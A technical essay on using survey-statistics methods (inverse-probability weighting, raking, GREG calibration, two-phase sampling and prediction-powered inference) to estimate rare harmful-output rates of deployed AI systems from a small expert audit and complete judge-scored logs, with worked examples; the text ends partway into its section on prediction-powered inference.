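# Raking and calibration weights for estimating rare harmful AI outputs from a small audit and complete logs

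## The measurement problem: few audited labels, signals for every interaction

Generalized raking is a family of methods from survey statistics for adjusting the weights of a small, carefully measured sample until its weighted totals match known totals for the whole population. National statistical offices do this routinely, often using totals from a census. Companies that run AI systems now have similar data. They can easily record every interaction, but judging whether an output is harmful takes so much more work that they do it for very few. The question is whether raking can combine these records and judgements into a good estimate of how often a deployed system produces harmful output.

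A provider might log a million interactions in a week. A judge, either an automated classifier or a language model prompted to act as one, scores every interaction for possible harm, but human experts have time to read and label only about two thousand. Those two thousand are the audit sample, and the provider trusts the experts' labels over the judge's scores. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an expert review of about this size, in which psychiatrists and psychologists read more than 1,800 model responses.

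### What the harm rate counts

The goal is to estimate the harm rate, which is the share of logged interactions in a stated period whose output a full audit would label harmful. Nobody carries out the full audit. The harm rate also depends on the labelling procedure, and experts differ. The clinicians who worked with OpenAI agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71–77% of the time. Reweighting the sample cannot resolve this disagreement, and a different panel of experts would in effect define a slightly different harm rate.

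The harm rate also depends on what counts as one interaction. In *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had shared publicly, and ran OpenAI's moderation classifier on them. The classifier flagged 3.2% of the chatbots' turns as toxic, while 5.8% of the conversations contained at least one flagged turn. Those conversations, roughly 8,300 of them, contained roughly 21,000 flagged turns, or about two and a half each on average. Counting by user gives a different rate again. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users but 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A rate per user also grows with the length of the period, since each person has more chances to be counted, whereas a rate per message need not. Harm rates are therefore hard to compare unless the unit and period are stated.

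### Sampling with known probabilities

A provider can generalize from an audit to the whole log only if it knows how each audited interaction was selected. In a probability sample, every interaction in the log has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) studies users who abuse chatbots. The paper reports that its human check covered the first rows of each file rather than a fresh random sample. One file was sorted by category, so the check of that file covered only one category. Of the first 29 turns that the automatic detectors had not flagged, four (14%) contained mistreatment. Nobody can confidently apply that rate to all the unflagged turns, because the 29 came from the top of a list in which turns were clustered.

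Conversations need not all have the same chance of being audited. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude, looking for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those on software development. Software conversations made up about 40% of the traffic. An auditor looking for that kind of harm would want conversations on relationships and lifestyle to make up a larger share of the audit than of the log.

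Suppose, then, that 100,000 of the million interactions concern sensitive topics and 900,000 do not, and the provider audits 1,000 of each. A sensitive interaction has a 1 in 100 chance of selection and any other a 1 in 900 chance. The design weight is one divided by that chance, so each audited interaction stands for 100 interactions in the first group and 900 in the second. Say the experts find six harmful cases among the sensitive interactions and one among the rest:

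| Group | Logged | Audited | Design weight | Harmful in audit | Estimated harmful in log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive topics | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 6 | 600 |
| Everything else | 900,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 1 | 900 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | | 7 | 1,500 |

The estimated harm rate is 1,500 in a million, or 0.15%. The raw share of harmful cases in the audit is seven in 2,000, or 0.35%, which is too high because the provider sampled more heavily where harm is common. More generally, Haziza and Beaumont (2017) show in *Construction of Weights in Surveys* that the bias of the unweighted figure grows with the correlation between a unit's chance of selection and the quantity of interest. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that audits concentrated on outputs about which a model reports low confidence can instead underrepresent the errors it makes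 confidently.

The weighted calculation is inverse-probability weighting (IPW). Write πₖ for the chance that interaction k enters the audit, and let yₖ be 1 if the experts label it harmful and 0 if they do not. With N interactions in the log,

estimated harm rate = (1/N) × Σ yₖ/πₖ, summed over the audited interactions.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over repeated draws, because interaction k enters the audit a fraction πₖ of the time and counts 1/πₖ times when it does, so on average it counts once. This holds even without a good judge or a model of where harm occurs.

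An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true rate. In the example, a single interaction with a weight of 900 accounts for more than half of the total. If the sample had missed it, the estimate would have been 0.06% instead of 0.15%. Haziza and Beaumont note that the weighted estimator tends to be unstable when the selection chances vary widely and are only weakly related to the quantity being measured.

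### Why two thousand labels are too few

Suppose every interaction has the same chance of selection and the true harm rate is 0.1%, or 1,000 harmful interactions in the million. That order of magnitude is realistic, since the most common severe pattern that Sharma and colleagues measured appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Rates this low still matter at scale. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also argues this, because outputs that are rare for a supposedly safe model would still occur once enough people use it.

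At a harm rate of 0.1%, a random audit of 2,000 interactions will contain two harmful cases on average. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is √(h(1−h)/n) for a harm rate h and n labels. Here it is √(0.001 × 0.999/2,000), or about 0.07 percentage points, which is about 70% of the harm rate itself. The chance that the audit contains no harmful cases is 0.999^2,000, or 13.5%. About one audit in twenty would contain five or more, giving an estimated harm rate of 0.25% or higher. To bring the standard error down to a tenth of the harm rate, the experts would have to label about 100,000 interactions.

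A plain audit is close to useless for rarer harms. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used automated graders to measure 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic. One of the rarest, disallowed self-harm content, occurred in 3.7 of every 100,000 assistant turns. At that rate, an audit of 2,000 turns would find no cases 93% of the time. Williams and colleagues suggest that future work on very rare failures should skew the sample toward likely cases and correct for the resulting bias. Design weights are a standard way to do this.

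An audit that finds no harmful outputs still puts an upper limit on the plausible harm rate. If the harm rate is h, the chance that n labels are all clean is (1−h)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on h of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This result is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credited the formula to Hanley, gave it for n above 30, and recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications. For 2,000 clean labels, the limit is 0.15%. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, the volume Sharma and colleagues assume for illustration, that audit result would be compatible with as many as 150,000 harmful conversations daily. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take 30,000 labels, all of them clean.

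The margin of error is hard to get right with so few cases. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, judge an interval by its coverage, the proportion of repeated samples in which it contains the true value. Coverage should be 95% for a 95% interval. The textbook 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fell short in their simulations, with coverage of 92.5% at 100 datapoints. It also has zero width when the sample contains no cases, which wrongly implies that the rate is known exactly.

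A few thousand labels can be too few for the textbook interval when harms are rare, although Bowyer and colleagues regard it as sound once a dataset has thousands of examples. Their simulations drew the true rate evenly from the whole range between 0 and 1, so values like 0.1% hardly ever came up. Near zero, the interval's reliability depends on the number of harmful cases rather than the number of labels. With 2,000 labels and a harm rate of 0.1%, the binomial distribution puts the textbook interval's coverage at about 86%, and nearly all the misses are audits that found no harmful cases. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, works better. For two harmful cases in 2,000 labels, it runs from about 0.03% to 0.36%, a thirteenfold range that fairly reflects what the audit has established. Taking several labels from one conversation would increase the uncertainty, because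 harmful turns cluster together and each further turn adds less information than a turn from a different conversation.

### What the judge can and cannot supply

The judge has scored all one million interactions, but the audit is still needed because the share the judge flags can be far from the share that is harmful. If 0.1% of the interactions are harmful, a judge that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would flag about 10,900 interactions, or 1.1% of the total. About 10,000 of the flagged interactions would be harmless.

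The 90% in that example is the judge's recall, the share of harmful outputs that it flags. The 1% is its false positive rate, the share of harmless outputs that it flags. Its precision, the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, is only about 8%. Precision depends on the traffic as much as on the judge. In a log where 5% of interactions are harmful, the same judge would have a precision of 83%. So a published precision, such as the 81% that AEI, an American think tank, cites for OpenAI's monitor of deceptive reasoning (alongside 84% recall), does not carry over to a rarer behaviour. One keyword flag in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* had a precision of 16.4%.

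Switching judges can also change the result. On the conversations that Yan and colleagues collected, the open classifier Detoxify marked 1.6% of chatbot turns as toxic, while OpenAI's moderation tool marked 3.2%. Claude ranked worst of the five chatbots under Detoxify, but Grok ranked worst under the OpenAI tool. Language coverage may explain part of the gap, since Detoxify could handle only about 73% of the data. The Claude sample was also small. Still, a provider with only flag rates could not tell which tool was more accurate.

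The flags are more useful as auxiliary variables. An auxiliary variable is anything recorded for every interaction, such as a judge's score, the topic, the language, or whether the user filed a report. It helps if it has some relation to harm and its total over the whole log is known, even if it doesn't measure harm accurately. *Incorporating auxiliary information to increase sampling precision*, a textbook chapter, gives the simplest case. If a survey's weighted sample is 52% male but the census figure is 50%, the statistician adjusts the weights until the weighted sample is also 50% male. Estimates of anything related to sex should then vary less from sample to sample. A provider can adjust its weights in the same way when its audit happens to contain too many flagged interactions.

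Survey statisticians call this arrangement two-phase sampling. They record easily collected variables for a large first sample, then measure the variable that is harder to collect on a subsample. Haziza and Beaumont describe its use for rare populations. Statistics Canada, for instance, identifies Aboriginal respondents through a long census form sent to about a quarter of the population, then draws a smaller sample of them. With complete logs, the first phase covers the entire population and so adds no sampling error.

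"Calibration" has two unrelated meanings. In survey work, it means changing the design weights as little as possible so that weighted totals in the sample equal the known totals. Särndal (2007), in *The calibration approach in survey theory and practice*, reviews it as a systematic way to bring auxiliary information into an estimate. "Calibration weights" always refers to this survey sense. In machine learning, a classifier is calibrated if its probabilities are accurate, so that about 80% of the outputs it scores at 0.8 are harmful. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* uses this second sense when it describes model confidence as "often miscalibrated". Doubling every score a judge produces would make the scores useless as probabilities but leave the calibration weights unchanged, because the sample total and the log total would both double.

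IPW discards whatever the log records about the 998,000 interactions that nobody audited. A tutorial from the Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute calls the plain IPW estimator "commonly used, but inefficient" for that reason, and applies generalized raking to a medical cohort of 5,763 people, 850 of whom had brain autopsies. Raking narrowed the confidence intervals and improved efficiency by up to 10%. That gain is small, and the outcome was far more common than one in a thousand.

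*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers some encouragement, although its method is not raking. The method combines language-model judges with randomly chosen human audits. Its statistical guarantees held in experiments where every judge's scores were shifted upward, and in others where all the judges failed together on about 8% of the items. The guarantees came from the random audit, and the judges affected only how many human labels the method needed. For raking, it remains to be established how much complete logs reduce the margin of error of a small audit, and under what conditions, especially when the audit may contain two harmful cases or none.

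## How generalized raking works and what has been proved about it

Raking began at the US Census Bureau, which in 1940 put some questions to only a sample of people and wanted tables from that sample to have the same row and column totals as tables from the full count. The statisticians W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan proposed changing the sample's cell counts as little as possible, as measured by squared differences, until the totals matched. Fienberg recounts in the biographical article *Deming, W. Edwards* that the equations proved too laborious for tables with three or more dimensions, so Deming and Stephan suggested scaling every row to its known total, then every column, and repeating until both matched. The Bureau adopted this shortcut under the name "raking".

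The shortcut solves a different problem from the one Deming and Stephan posed. Stephan reported in 1942 that it does not reach the least-squares answer. Fienberg, in *An Iterative Procedure for Estimation in Contingency Tables*, later gave a simple proof that it does converge for two-way tables. *Calibration Estimators and Generalized Raking Techniques in Survey Sampling* (Deville and Särndal, 1990), a report that preceded their influential 1992 article, placed least squares and raking in a single family. The idea came from regression estimation. In *Comments on “Jean-Claude Deville’s contributions to survey theory and official statistics”* (2023), Särndal recalls noticing that the weights implied by the regression estimator reproduce the known auxiliary totals exactly. He and Deville then looked for other weights with this property.

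### From a distance to a set of weights

Each audited interaction k has a design weight dₖ and a list of auxiliary variables xₖ, such as the constant 1, a flag from the judge (1 or 0) and an indicator for English. Write t for the list of the auxiliaries' known totals over the whole log. Deville and Särndal define the calibration weights wₖ as those that minimise

Σ dₖ G(wₖ/dₖ), subject to Σ wₖxₖ = t,

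with both sums running over the audited interactions. The function G measures distance. It is zero when the new weight equals the old one, and it rises ever more steeply as their ratio moves away from 1.

Lagrange multipliers turn this into an equation for each weight. Every auxiliary gets one multiplier, and λ stands for the list of them. Write xₖ'λ for the sum of interaction k's auxiliary values, each times its multiplier, and g for the derivative of G. At the minimum, g(wₖ/dₖ) = xₖ'λ for every audited interaction. Inverting g gives

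wₖ = dₖ F(xₖ'λ), where F is the inverse of g.

Each interaction's final weight is therefore its design weight times an adjustment factor. The factor depends only on what the log records about the interaction, not on the experts' labels, so a provider can use one set of weights for every kind of harm the audit covers.

Ardilly, Haziza and colleagues (2023), in *Jean-Claude Deville’s contributions to survey theory and official statistics*, list the usual choices of distance. Below, r is the ratio wₖ/dₖ, u is xₖ'λ, and L and U are limits that the statistician sets on the ratio:

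| Distance | G(r) | F(u) | Resulting weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chi-square (GREG) | (r − 1)²/2 | 1 + u | Can be negative |
| Kullback–Leibler (classical raking) | r log r − r + 1 | exp(u) | Positive, no upper limit |
| Inverse Kullback–Leibler | r − 1 − log r | 1/(1 − u) | Positive, no upper limit |
| Hellinger | 2(√r − 1)² | 1/(1 − u/2)² | Positive, no upper limit |
| Truncated chi-square | (r − 1)²/2 between L and U | 1 + u, cut off at L and U | Between L and U times the design weight |
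| Logit | A longer formula | An S-shaped curve from L to U | Between L and U times the design weight |

For the chi-square distance, g is r − 1, so the factor is 1 + u, which gives the regression estimator (GREG). For the Kullback–Leibler distance, g is log r, so the factor is exp(u). The exponential of a sum is a product, so each auxiliary multiplies the weight by its own constant. Scaling rows and then columns does the same thing, so Deming and Stephan's shortcut minimises this distance.

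Substituting the formula for wₖ into the constraints gives the equations that determine the multipliers, Σ dₖF(xₖ'λ)xₖ = t, with one equation per auxiliary. For GREG the equations are linear and have an explicit solution, λ = (Σ dₖxₖxₖ')⁻¹(t − Σ dₖxₖ). For other members Deville and Särndal use Newton's method, which starts at λ = 0, solves a linear approximation to the equations, and repeats from the new λ. Every F in the table has value 1 and slope 1 at zero, so the first step gives GREG's multipliers. Three to five steps are usually enough. Scaling rows and columns in turn may need 15 to 20 rounds to reach the same answer, although it avoids inverting a matrix.

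### A worked example

Suppose a provider logs 10,000 interactions and audits 200 of them at random, so each audited interaction has a design weight of 50. In the full log, the judge flagged 700 interactions, and 5,600 are in English. The audit happens to contain 10 flagged interactions and 120 in English. Multiplying by 50 gives estimates of 500 flagged interactions, which is 200 too few, and 6,000 in English, which is 400 too many.

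Raking first scales the flagged interactions by 700/500, or 1.4, and the unflagged ones by 9,300/9,500, or 0.979. It then scales the English interactions by 5,600/6,000, or 0.933, and the others by 4,400/4,000, or 1.1. A flagged English interaction ends with a weight of 50 × 1.4 × 0.933, or 65.3.

| Cell | Audited | Design weight | Raked weight | GREG weight | Raked total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
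| Flagged, English | 6 | 50 | 65.3 | 66.7 | 392 |
| Flagged, other | 4 | 50 | 77.0 | 75.0 | 308 |
| Unflagged, English | 114 | 50 | 45.7 | 45.6 | 5,208 |
| Unflagged, other | 76 | 50 | 53.8 | 53.9 | 4,092 |

The raked totals add up to 700 flagged interactions and 5,600 in English. One round was enough only because English made up 60% of both the flagged and the unflagged interactions in the audit. Otherwise, scaling by language would have changed the flag totals, and the provider would have needed another round.

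Say the experts find two harmful cases among the flagged English interactions and one among the unflagged interactions in other languages. IPW counts each as 50 and estimates 150 harmful interactions in the log. Raking gives 2 × 65.33 + 53.84 = 184.5, which raises the estimated harm rate from 1.50% to 1.85%. The estimate goes up because flagged interactions were more often harmful and made up a smaller share of the audit than of the log.

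GREG estimates 187.3 harmful interactions. In the audit, two of the ten flagged interactions were harmful, compared with one of the 190 unflagged, a difference of 19.5 percentage points. The audit's weighted total of flagged interactions is 200 below the 700 in the logs, so GREG's regression adds 0.195 × 200, or about 39 harmful interactions. It subtracts about two because the audit overestimates the number of English interactions. Newton's method would start with the same regression. Its first step gives the flag a multiplier of 0.421, but using that step's multipliers in the exponential formula produces about 748 flagged interactions instead of 700. Further steps reduce the multiplier to 0.358, where the totals match.

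A provider with complete logs also knows how many of the flagged interactions are in English, which a statistical office working from separate tables may not know. The provider could match all four cell counts directly, weighting each audited interaction by its cell's count in the log divided by that cell's count in the audit. Deville and Särndal prefer this when every cell has enough sampled units, but here one cell has only four. Ten yes-or-no auxiliaries would define 1,024 cells, most of them empty in an audit of 200, whereas raking on the separate totals would need only eleven constraints, including the one for the size of the log. Deville and Särndal judge that matching the separate totals is often almost as good as matching the cell counts. It does worse when auxiliaries interact, for instance if the judge's flags are reliable in English and nearly worthless in other languages.

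### Negative and extreme weights

GREG's weights can be negative. When flags and language are unrelated in the audit, as in the example, GREG's adjustment factor is the sum of the two scaling ratios minus 1, while raking's is their product. Suppose the log contained only 0.4 times as many flagged interactions as estimated from the weighted audit, and 0.5 times as many in English. GREG's factor for a flagged English interaction would be 0.4 + 0.5 − 1, or −0.1, which would change its weight from 50 to −5. If that interaction were harmful, it would lower the estimated number of harmful interactions. Raking would give it a factor of 0.2 and a weight of 10.

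Raking can instead produce very large weights. With scaling ratios of 5 and 4, raking would multiply a base weight of 50 by 20, giving 1,000, while GREG would multiply it by 8, giving 400. One harmful case with a weight of 1,000 would dominate the estimate. Ratios this large are unlikely for common auxiliaries in a random audit, but an audit can easily underrepresent a rare category.

The truncated and logit distances keep every weight within set limits, such as half and twice the design weight. Deville and Särndal suggest trying several limits and choosing ones that give sensible weights, but warn that some limits leave no solution. In the example, ten flagged interactions have to represent 700, so their average weight has to be 70, and no upper limit below 1.4 times the design weight can work. If the audit contained no flagged interactions, no weights could reproduce the total of 700. When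 there is no solution, Deville and Särndal fall back on the design weights.

Limits on the weights can also change the estimate. *Understanding calibration estimators in survey sampling* (Mohl and Singh, 1996) compared several methods on a real dataset. They all behaved much like regression when the limits were loose, but differed from one another when the limits were tight.

### Why the members agree in large samples

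Deville and Särndal's central theorem is that every member of the family becomes equivalent to GREG as the sample grows. With n labels, the difference between the audit's weighted totals and the log totals, relative to the size of the log, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the multipliers shrink at the same rate. Near zero, every F(u) is 1 + u plus a remainder of order u², so the members' estimates of the harm rate differ from GREG's only by an amount of order 1/n, while the sampling error is of order 1/√n. Quadrupling the audit therefore halves the sampling error but cuts the gap between raking and GREG to about a quarter.

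In the example, raking and GREG already differ by less than three harmful cases, while the standard error of either estimate is about 80. Deville and Särndal also found little difference in variance between members of the family in simulations with modest to fairly large samples. They recommend choosing by how the weights look and how easy they are to compute.

Since the members share GREG's large-sample variance, that variance depends on GREG's residuals. Imagine regressing harm on the auxiliaries over the entire log, with every interaction labelled. The residual for an interaction is its label minus the regression's prediction. The calibrated estimate varies from sample to sample only as much as an IPW estimate of the total residual would. Lumley, Shaw and Dai (2011), in *Connections between Survey Calibration Estimators and Semiparametric Models for Incomplete Data*, put the result in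 a simple form. Write ρ² for the share of the variance in harm that the regression explains. For an audit that selects every interaction with the same chance,

variance of the estimated harm rate ≈ (1 − ρ²) × h(1 − h)/n,

where h is the harm rate. An ρ² of 0.5 is worth as much as doubling the number of labels, and halving the standard error takes an ρ² of 0.75.

In the worked example, the ρ² estimated from the audited labels is about 0.12, so the standard error falls only from about 86 harmful cases to about 81. This ρ² is a rough guess because it is based on only three harmful cases. To estimate the variance, Deville and Särndal apply GREG's variance formula to the audited residuals with the calibrated weights, whichever distance function produced those weights.

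Calibration improves an estimate by changing weights that were already correct, which many statisticians have found paradoxical. Lumley and colleagues explain it by splitting harm into the part that the regression predicts and the residual. IPW estimates both parts from the audit, while calibration estimates only the residual from the audit and takes the predicted part from the log, where the totals are known. Lumley and colleagues compare this to a randomized trial, in which adjusting for the characteristics patients had at the start can make the result more precise, even though randomization already makes the groups comparable on average.

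### Why a poor regression does not bias the estimate

The estimate does not depend on the linear regression of harm on flags and languages being correct. The regression is plainly wrong as a description of how harm arises, because harm is either 0 or 1 and the regression can predict a probability below zero.

The simplest way to see this is with predictions fixed before the audit. Let cₖ be a prediction for each logged interaction, however bad. Add up the predictions over the whole log, then correct the sum with the audited errors:

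estimated harm rate = (1/N) × [Σ cₖ over the log + Σ (yₖ − cₖ)/πₖ over the audit],

where N is the size of the log, yₖ the expert's label and πₖ the chance of selection. Over repeated audits, the correction averages Σ(yₖ − cₖ) over the log, the predictions cancel, and the true rate remains. Wu (2023), in *Calibration Techniques for Model-based Prediction and Doubly Robust Estimation*, notes that this estimator is exactly unbiased for any known numbers cₖ, and traces it to work of 1976 by Cassel, Särndal and Wretman. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a more recent machine-learning method, has the same basic form. Bad predictions leave large errors to be estimated from the audit, and that costs precision.

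GREG instead estimates its regression coefficients from the same audit. Lumley and colleagues show that the GREG estimate equals the estimate with ideal coefficients, which is unbiased, plus the error in the coefficients multiplied by the error in the audit's auxiliary totals. This product can cause small-sample bias because both errors come from the same interactions and can be correlated, so their product need not average out to zero. Each error shrinks like 1/√n, so the product shrinks like 1/n and eventually becomes negligible beside the standard error.

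The coefficients can be very unstable when there are few harmful cases. If the experts had found only one harmful interaction among the ten flagged ones, instead of two, the correction for the missing flags would have been about 19 cases instead of 39.

Adding more auxiliaries makes this worse. Lumley and colleagues cite a calculation by Judkins and others confirming that uncertainty in the coefficients matters when ρ² is small and there are many coefficients. As a rough guide, the standard result for normally distributed data is that estimating p coefficients multiplies the variance by (n − 2)/(n − p − 2). With 200 labels and 20 auxiliaries, that factor is 1.11, so the auxiliaries must explain about 10% of the variance in harm to offset the increase. Labels of a rare harm are far from normally distributed, so the true increase could be larger.

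Some statisticians have objected to relying on the sampling design in this way. Särndal recalls that when he and his co-authors published their regression estimator in 1976, the discussant T.M.F. Smith asked why the selection probabilities should take precedence over the model. Smith argued that a regression good enough to build the estimate should be good enough to judge it. A correct model can do better, and Lumley and colleagues give a case in which logistic regression is more efficient than any calibration estimator if its model holds exactly. Särndal answered that large-sample unbiasedness under the design protects against a false model. That protection matters for an audit of harmful output because nobody knows the true relation between logged signals and harm, and it can change whenever users find a new way to misuse a system.

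The protection depends on getting labels for the whole sample. If experts skip some interactions, perhaps because they are too long or in a language nobody on the panel reads, the provider no longer knows the chance of obtaining each label. Skinner shows in *Calibration Weighting And Non-Sampling Errors* that the calibrated weights then stop converging to the design weights and that the choice of distance affects the bias. Ardilly and colleagues add that choosing a distance in this case means assuming a model of who responds. Calibration can still reduce the bias from missing labels, but the equivalence theorem no longer applies.

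### When the log is itself a sample

A provider that can't run its judge on everything might record the language of every interaction, run an expensive language-model judge on a random 20,000, and send 2,000 of those to experts. This is two-phase sampling, and calibration works in the same way. The provider adjusts the weights of the 2,000 until their weighted total of judge scores matches the weighted total for the 20,000. It can also match the known language totals for all the traffic.

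The error then has two parts. R-Forge, a site that hosts statistical software, describes the calculation in R-Forge's *Computations for multiphase sampling*. The error from choosing the 20,000 and the error from choosing the 2,000 are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and calibrating the 2,000 to the 20,000 leaves only residuals in the second variance. For simple random samples of n₁ judged and n labelled interactions from a much larger log, this becomes

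variance ≈ h(1 − h) × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/n₁].

If the judge's scores explain half the variance in harm, judging 20,000 interactions reduces the estimate's variance to 55% of the IPW figure, and judging every interaction would reduce it to 50%. A judged sample ten times the size of the audit therefore achieves most of the gain available from complete logs.

Merkouris (2022), in *Optimal linear estimation in two-phase sampling*, derived the most precise unbiased combination of the totals available from both phases. This combination is a calibration estimator, which makes the two samples' auxiliary totals agree with each other and with any known population totals. Its advantage over IPW depends on how strongly the auxiliaries correlate with the outcome and on the difference between the two sample sizes. The optimal version requires estimates of variances and covariances, so Merkouris also gives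 a regression estimator as an easier approximation.

A complete log is still a first-phase sample if the provider wants to learn about the process that generates its traffic, not just one week's traffic. Tsiatis and Davidian (2011), in *Discussions*, a comment on the paper by Lumley and colleagues, note that survey statisticians usually estimate the total of a fixed population, while research on incomplete data usually treats the observed units as draws from a larger, hypothetical one. With a million logged interactions and 2,000 labels, treating the log as a sample adds very little variance. The variance formula does not account for changes in the users or the AI system after that week.

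### The best auxiliary is a predicted probability of harm

Biostatisticians arrived at nearly the same estimators through work on missing data. In 1994 James Robins and co-authors introduced augmented inverse-probability weighted (AIPW) estimators, which take the IPW total and add Σ(1 − Rₖ/πₖ)φₖ over all units. Here Rₖ is 1 for a unit with a measured outcome and 0 otherwise, and φₖ is any function of data available for every unit. The added term averages zero, so a good choice of φₖ can reduce the variance without introducing bias. Setting φₖ to the regression prediction gives GREG. Lumley and colleagues found little contact between the two fields, with no paper in the Web of Science database citing both the 1994 work and either of the main calibration articles by Deville, Särndal and co-authors.

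In missing-data studies, the researcher usually has to estimate πₖ as well. AIPW estimators are popular there because they are "doubly robust", which means they converge to the true value if either the model for πₖ or the model for the outcome is correct. Tsiatis and Davidian describe simulations where a standard doubly robust estimator performed poorly when both models were slightly wrong or some estimates of πₖ were very small. A provider that draws its own audit knows πₖ, so both models can't be wrong. It can limit the problem of small πₖ by not giving any interaction a tiny chance of selection.

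Very unequal selection chances still affect precision. GREG's coefficients minimise the squared residuals over the log, but a rarely selected interaction adds more to the variance than a frequently selected one with the same residual. Tsiatis and Davidian describe a regression that accounts for this by weighting each audited interaction by (1 − πₖ)/πₖ². They expect smaller gains from it in surveys than in missing-data studies, because survey designers control the selection chances.

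The AIPW theory also identifies the best auxiliary, which is the expected value of a unit's influence function given everything known in the first phase. The influence function measures how much the unit moves the estimate. For a harm rate, it is yₖ − h, up to scale, so its expected value given the log is the probability that interaction k is harmful, minus the constant h. Tsiatis and Davidian state more generally that the best φₖ for estimating any mean is the expected outcome given the auxiliaries.

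A provider can approximate this by fitting a model to its labels, predicting a probability of harm for every logged interaction, and calibrating the audit weights to the total of those predictions. Survey statisticians call this model calibration. According to Wu, the estimate converges on the true value even if the model is wrong, and in large samples, uncertainty in the model's parameters does not add to the variance. The model can capture nonlinear relationships that a linear regression on the raw signals would miss. It can also condense dozens of signals into one constraint, which helps when the audit is small, although a flexible model fitted to a handful of harmful cases may predict poorly.

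Model calibration requires the values of the auxiliary variables for every unit in the population, not just their totals. A provider with complete logs can meet this condition, though Ardilly and colleagues note that household surveys typically cannot. The model can be complex. *Debiased calibration estimation using generalized entropy in survey sampling* (2024), which proposes an alternative to Deville and Särndal's framework, cites versions of model calibration that use neural networks and random forests.

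The best auxiliary depends on the quantity being estimated. If the provider wants the harm rate for English interactions alone, the auxiliary should equal the predicted probability of harm for English interactions and zero for all others, because interactions in other languages don't affect that rate. Matching only the total of predictions across all languages would lose some precision. Lumley and colleagues work through the equivalent case for a subpopulation total. The ideal auxiliary can be hard to work out for more complicated quantities, but they report that a reasonable approximation may be almost as efficient.

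### Inaccurate signals and mismatched signals

Errors in the logged signals do not bias a large-sample estimate, provided that the audit and the log totals contain the same errors. Such errors are common. Judges miss harmful outputs and flag harmless ones, topic labels are crude, and users file mistaken reports. Skinner gives the example of a business survey that uses the number of employees on an official register. If the register is out of date, its figures correlate less well with the quantities of interest and the estimates become less precise, but they do not become biased, because the sampled firms' figures and the population total come from the same register.

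Bias can arise when the survey and the official records measure the same variable differently. Skinner cites Steel's analysis of unemployment in Great Britain, where the number of people claiming unemployment benefit was known from official records. Adjusting the Labour Force Survey to match that number could reduce the variance of the unemployment estimate by 35%. But survey respondents under-reported their claims, so the adjustment gave too much weight to those who did report one. This could make the estimate 12% too high, a bias that far outweighed the gain in precision.

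Marella, in *The effect of measurement errors on the calibrated weights*, derives an approximate formula for the bias of GREG with a single auxiliary variable. The bias is the regression coefficient times the amount by which the total used for calibration exceeds the total that the sample's way of measuring would give over the whole population. In the worked example, suppose the live judge flagged 700 interactions, but the provider reran a newer judge on the audited ones, and the newer judge would have flagged only 600 in the full log. With 0.195 extra harmful cases per flag, the estimate would be too high by about 20 cases, or roughly a tenth. A bigger audit would reduce the standard error but not this bias.

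Similar mismatches could arise if a provider updated its judge halfway through the week and rescored only the audited interactions, or if it removed duplicates from the audit but not from the log totals. An expert could also cause a mismatch by correcting a wrong topic while labelling an interaction. The corrected topic will probably relate more closely to harm, but the log total still counts the uncorrected topics. Skinner makes the same point about the business register, where replacing the recorded number of employees with a better figure from the survey may lower the variance but is likely to introduce bias.

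The remedy is to use the value originally logged for each audited interaction, even if it is wrong. Skinner notes that survey statisticians can sometimes match respondents to official records for this purpose, although practical obstacles or confidentiality often prevent it. A provider draws its audit from the log, so it normally has the matching records already. To use a better judge, it has to run that judge on the whole log or on a large random sample of it.

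A mismatch between the survey data and the known totals can occasionally help. Skinner describes a survey in which British opticians kept diaries of the sight tests they carried out. The survey estimated 1.579 million publicly funded tests in one quarter, but official records showed 1.672 million. Scaling the survey up to match raised the estimate of private tests from 1.578 million to 1.670 million. This corrected the private figure if opticians forgot to record the same share of both kinds of test, but introduced an error if the official records were wrong. To justify the same correction in an audit, a provider would have to assume that experts overlook harm at the same rate as the audited data understate the flags, and it would have little reason to believe that.

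Skinner also recommends a Wald test before calibrating. It compares the audit's design-weighted auxiliary totals with the known totals, allowing for random sampling differences. In the worked example, the test statistic for flags and language is about 3.0, well below the 5.99 needed to reject agreement at the 5% level, so chance can explain the missing flags and the surplus of English. With only 200 labels, the test would miss many real mismatches. A rejection could result from either missing labels or a difference in measurement, and the provider would have to investigate its data collection to find out which.

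## Raking, prediction-powered inference and correction for judge error

Machine-learning researchers combine a few trusted labels with predictions for everything else using prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023. Others have since applied it to language-model judges. For estimating a harm rate, PPI is nearly the same as raking. An older correction, devised for imperfect medical screening tests, works on a different principle and can fail badly when harm is rare.

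### Two names for the same estimator

Suppose every interaction has the same chance of entering the audit. Write ȳ for the share of audited interactions that the experts label harmful, c̄ for the judge's average score in the audit, and C̄ for its average score over the whole log. PPI starts from the average score in the log and adds the average error found in the audit:

PPI = C̄ + (ȳ − c̄).

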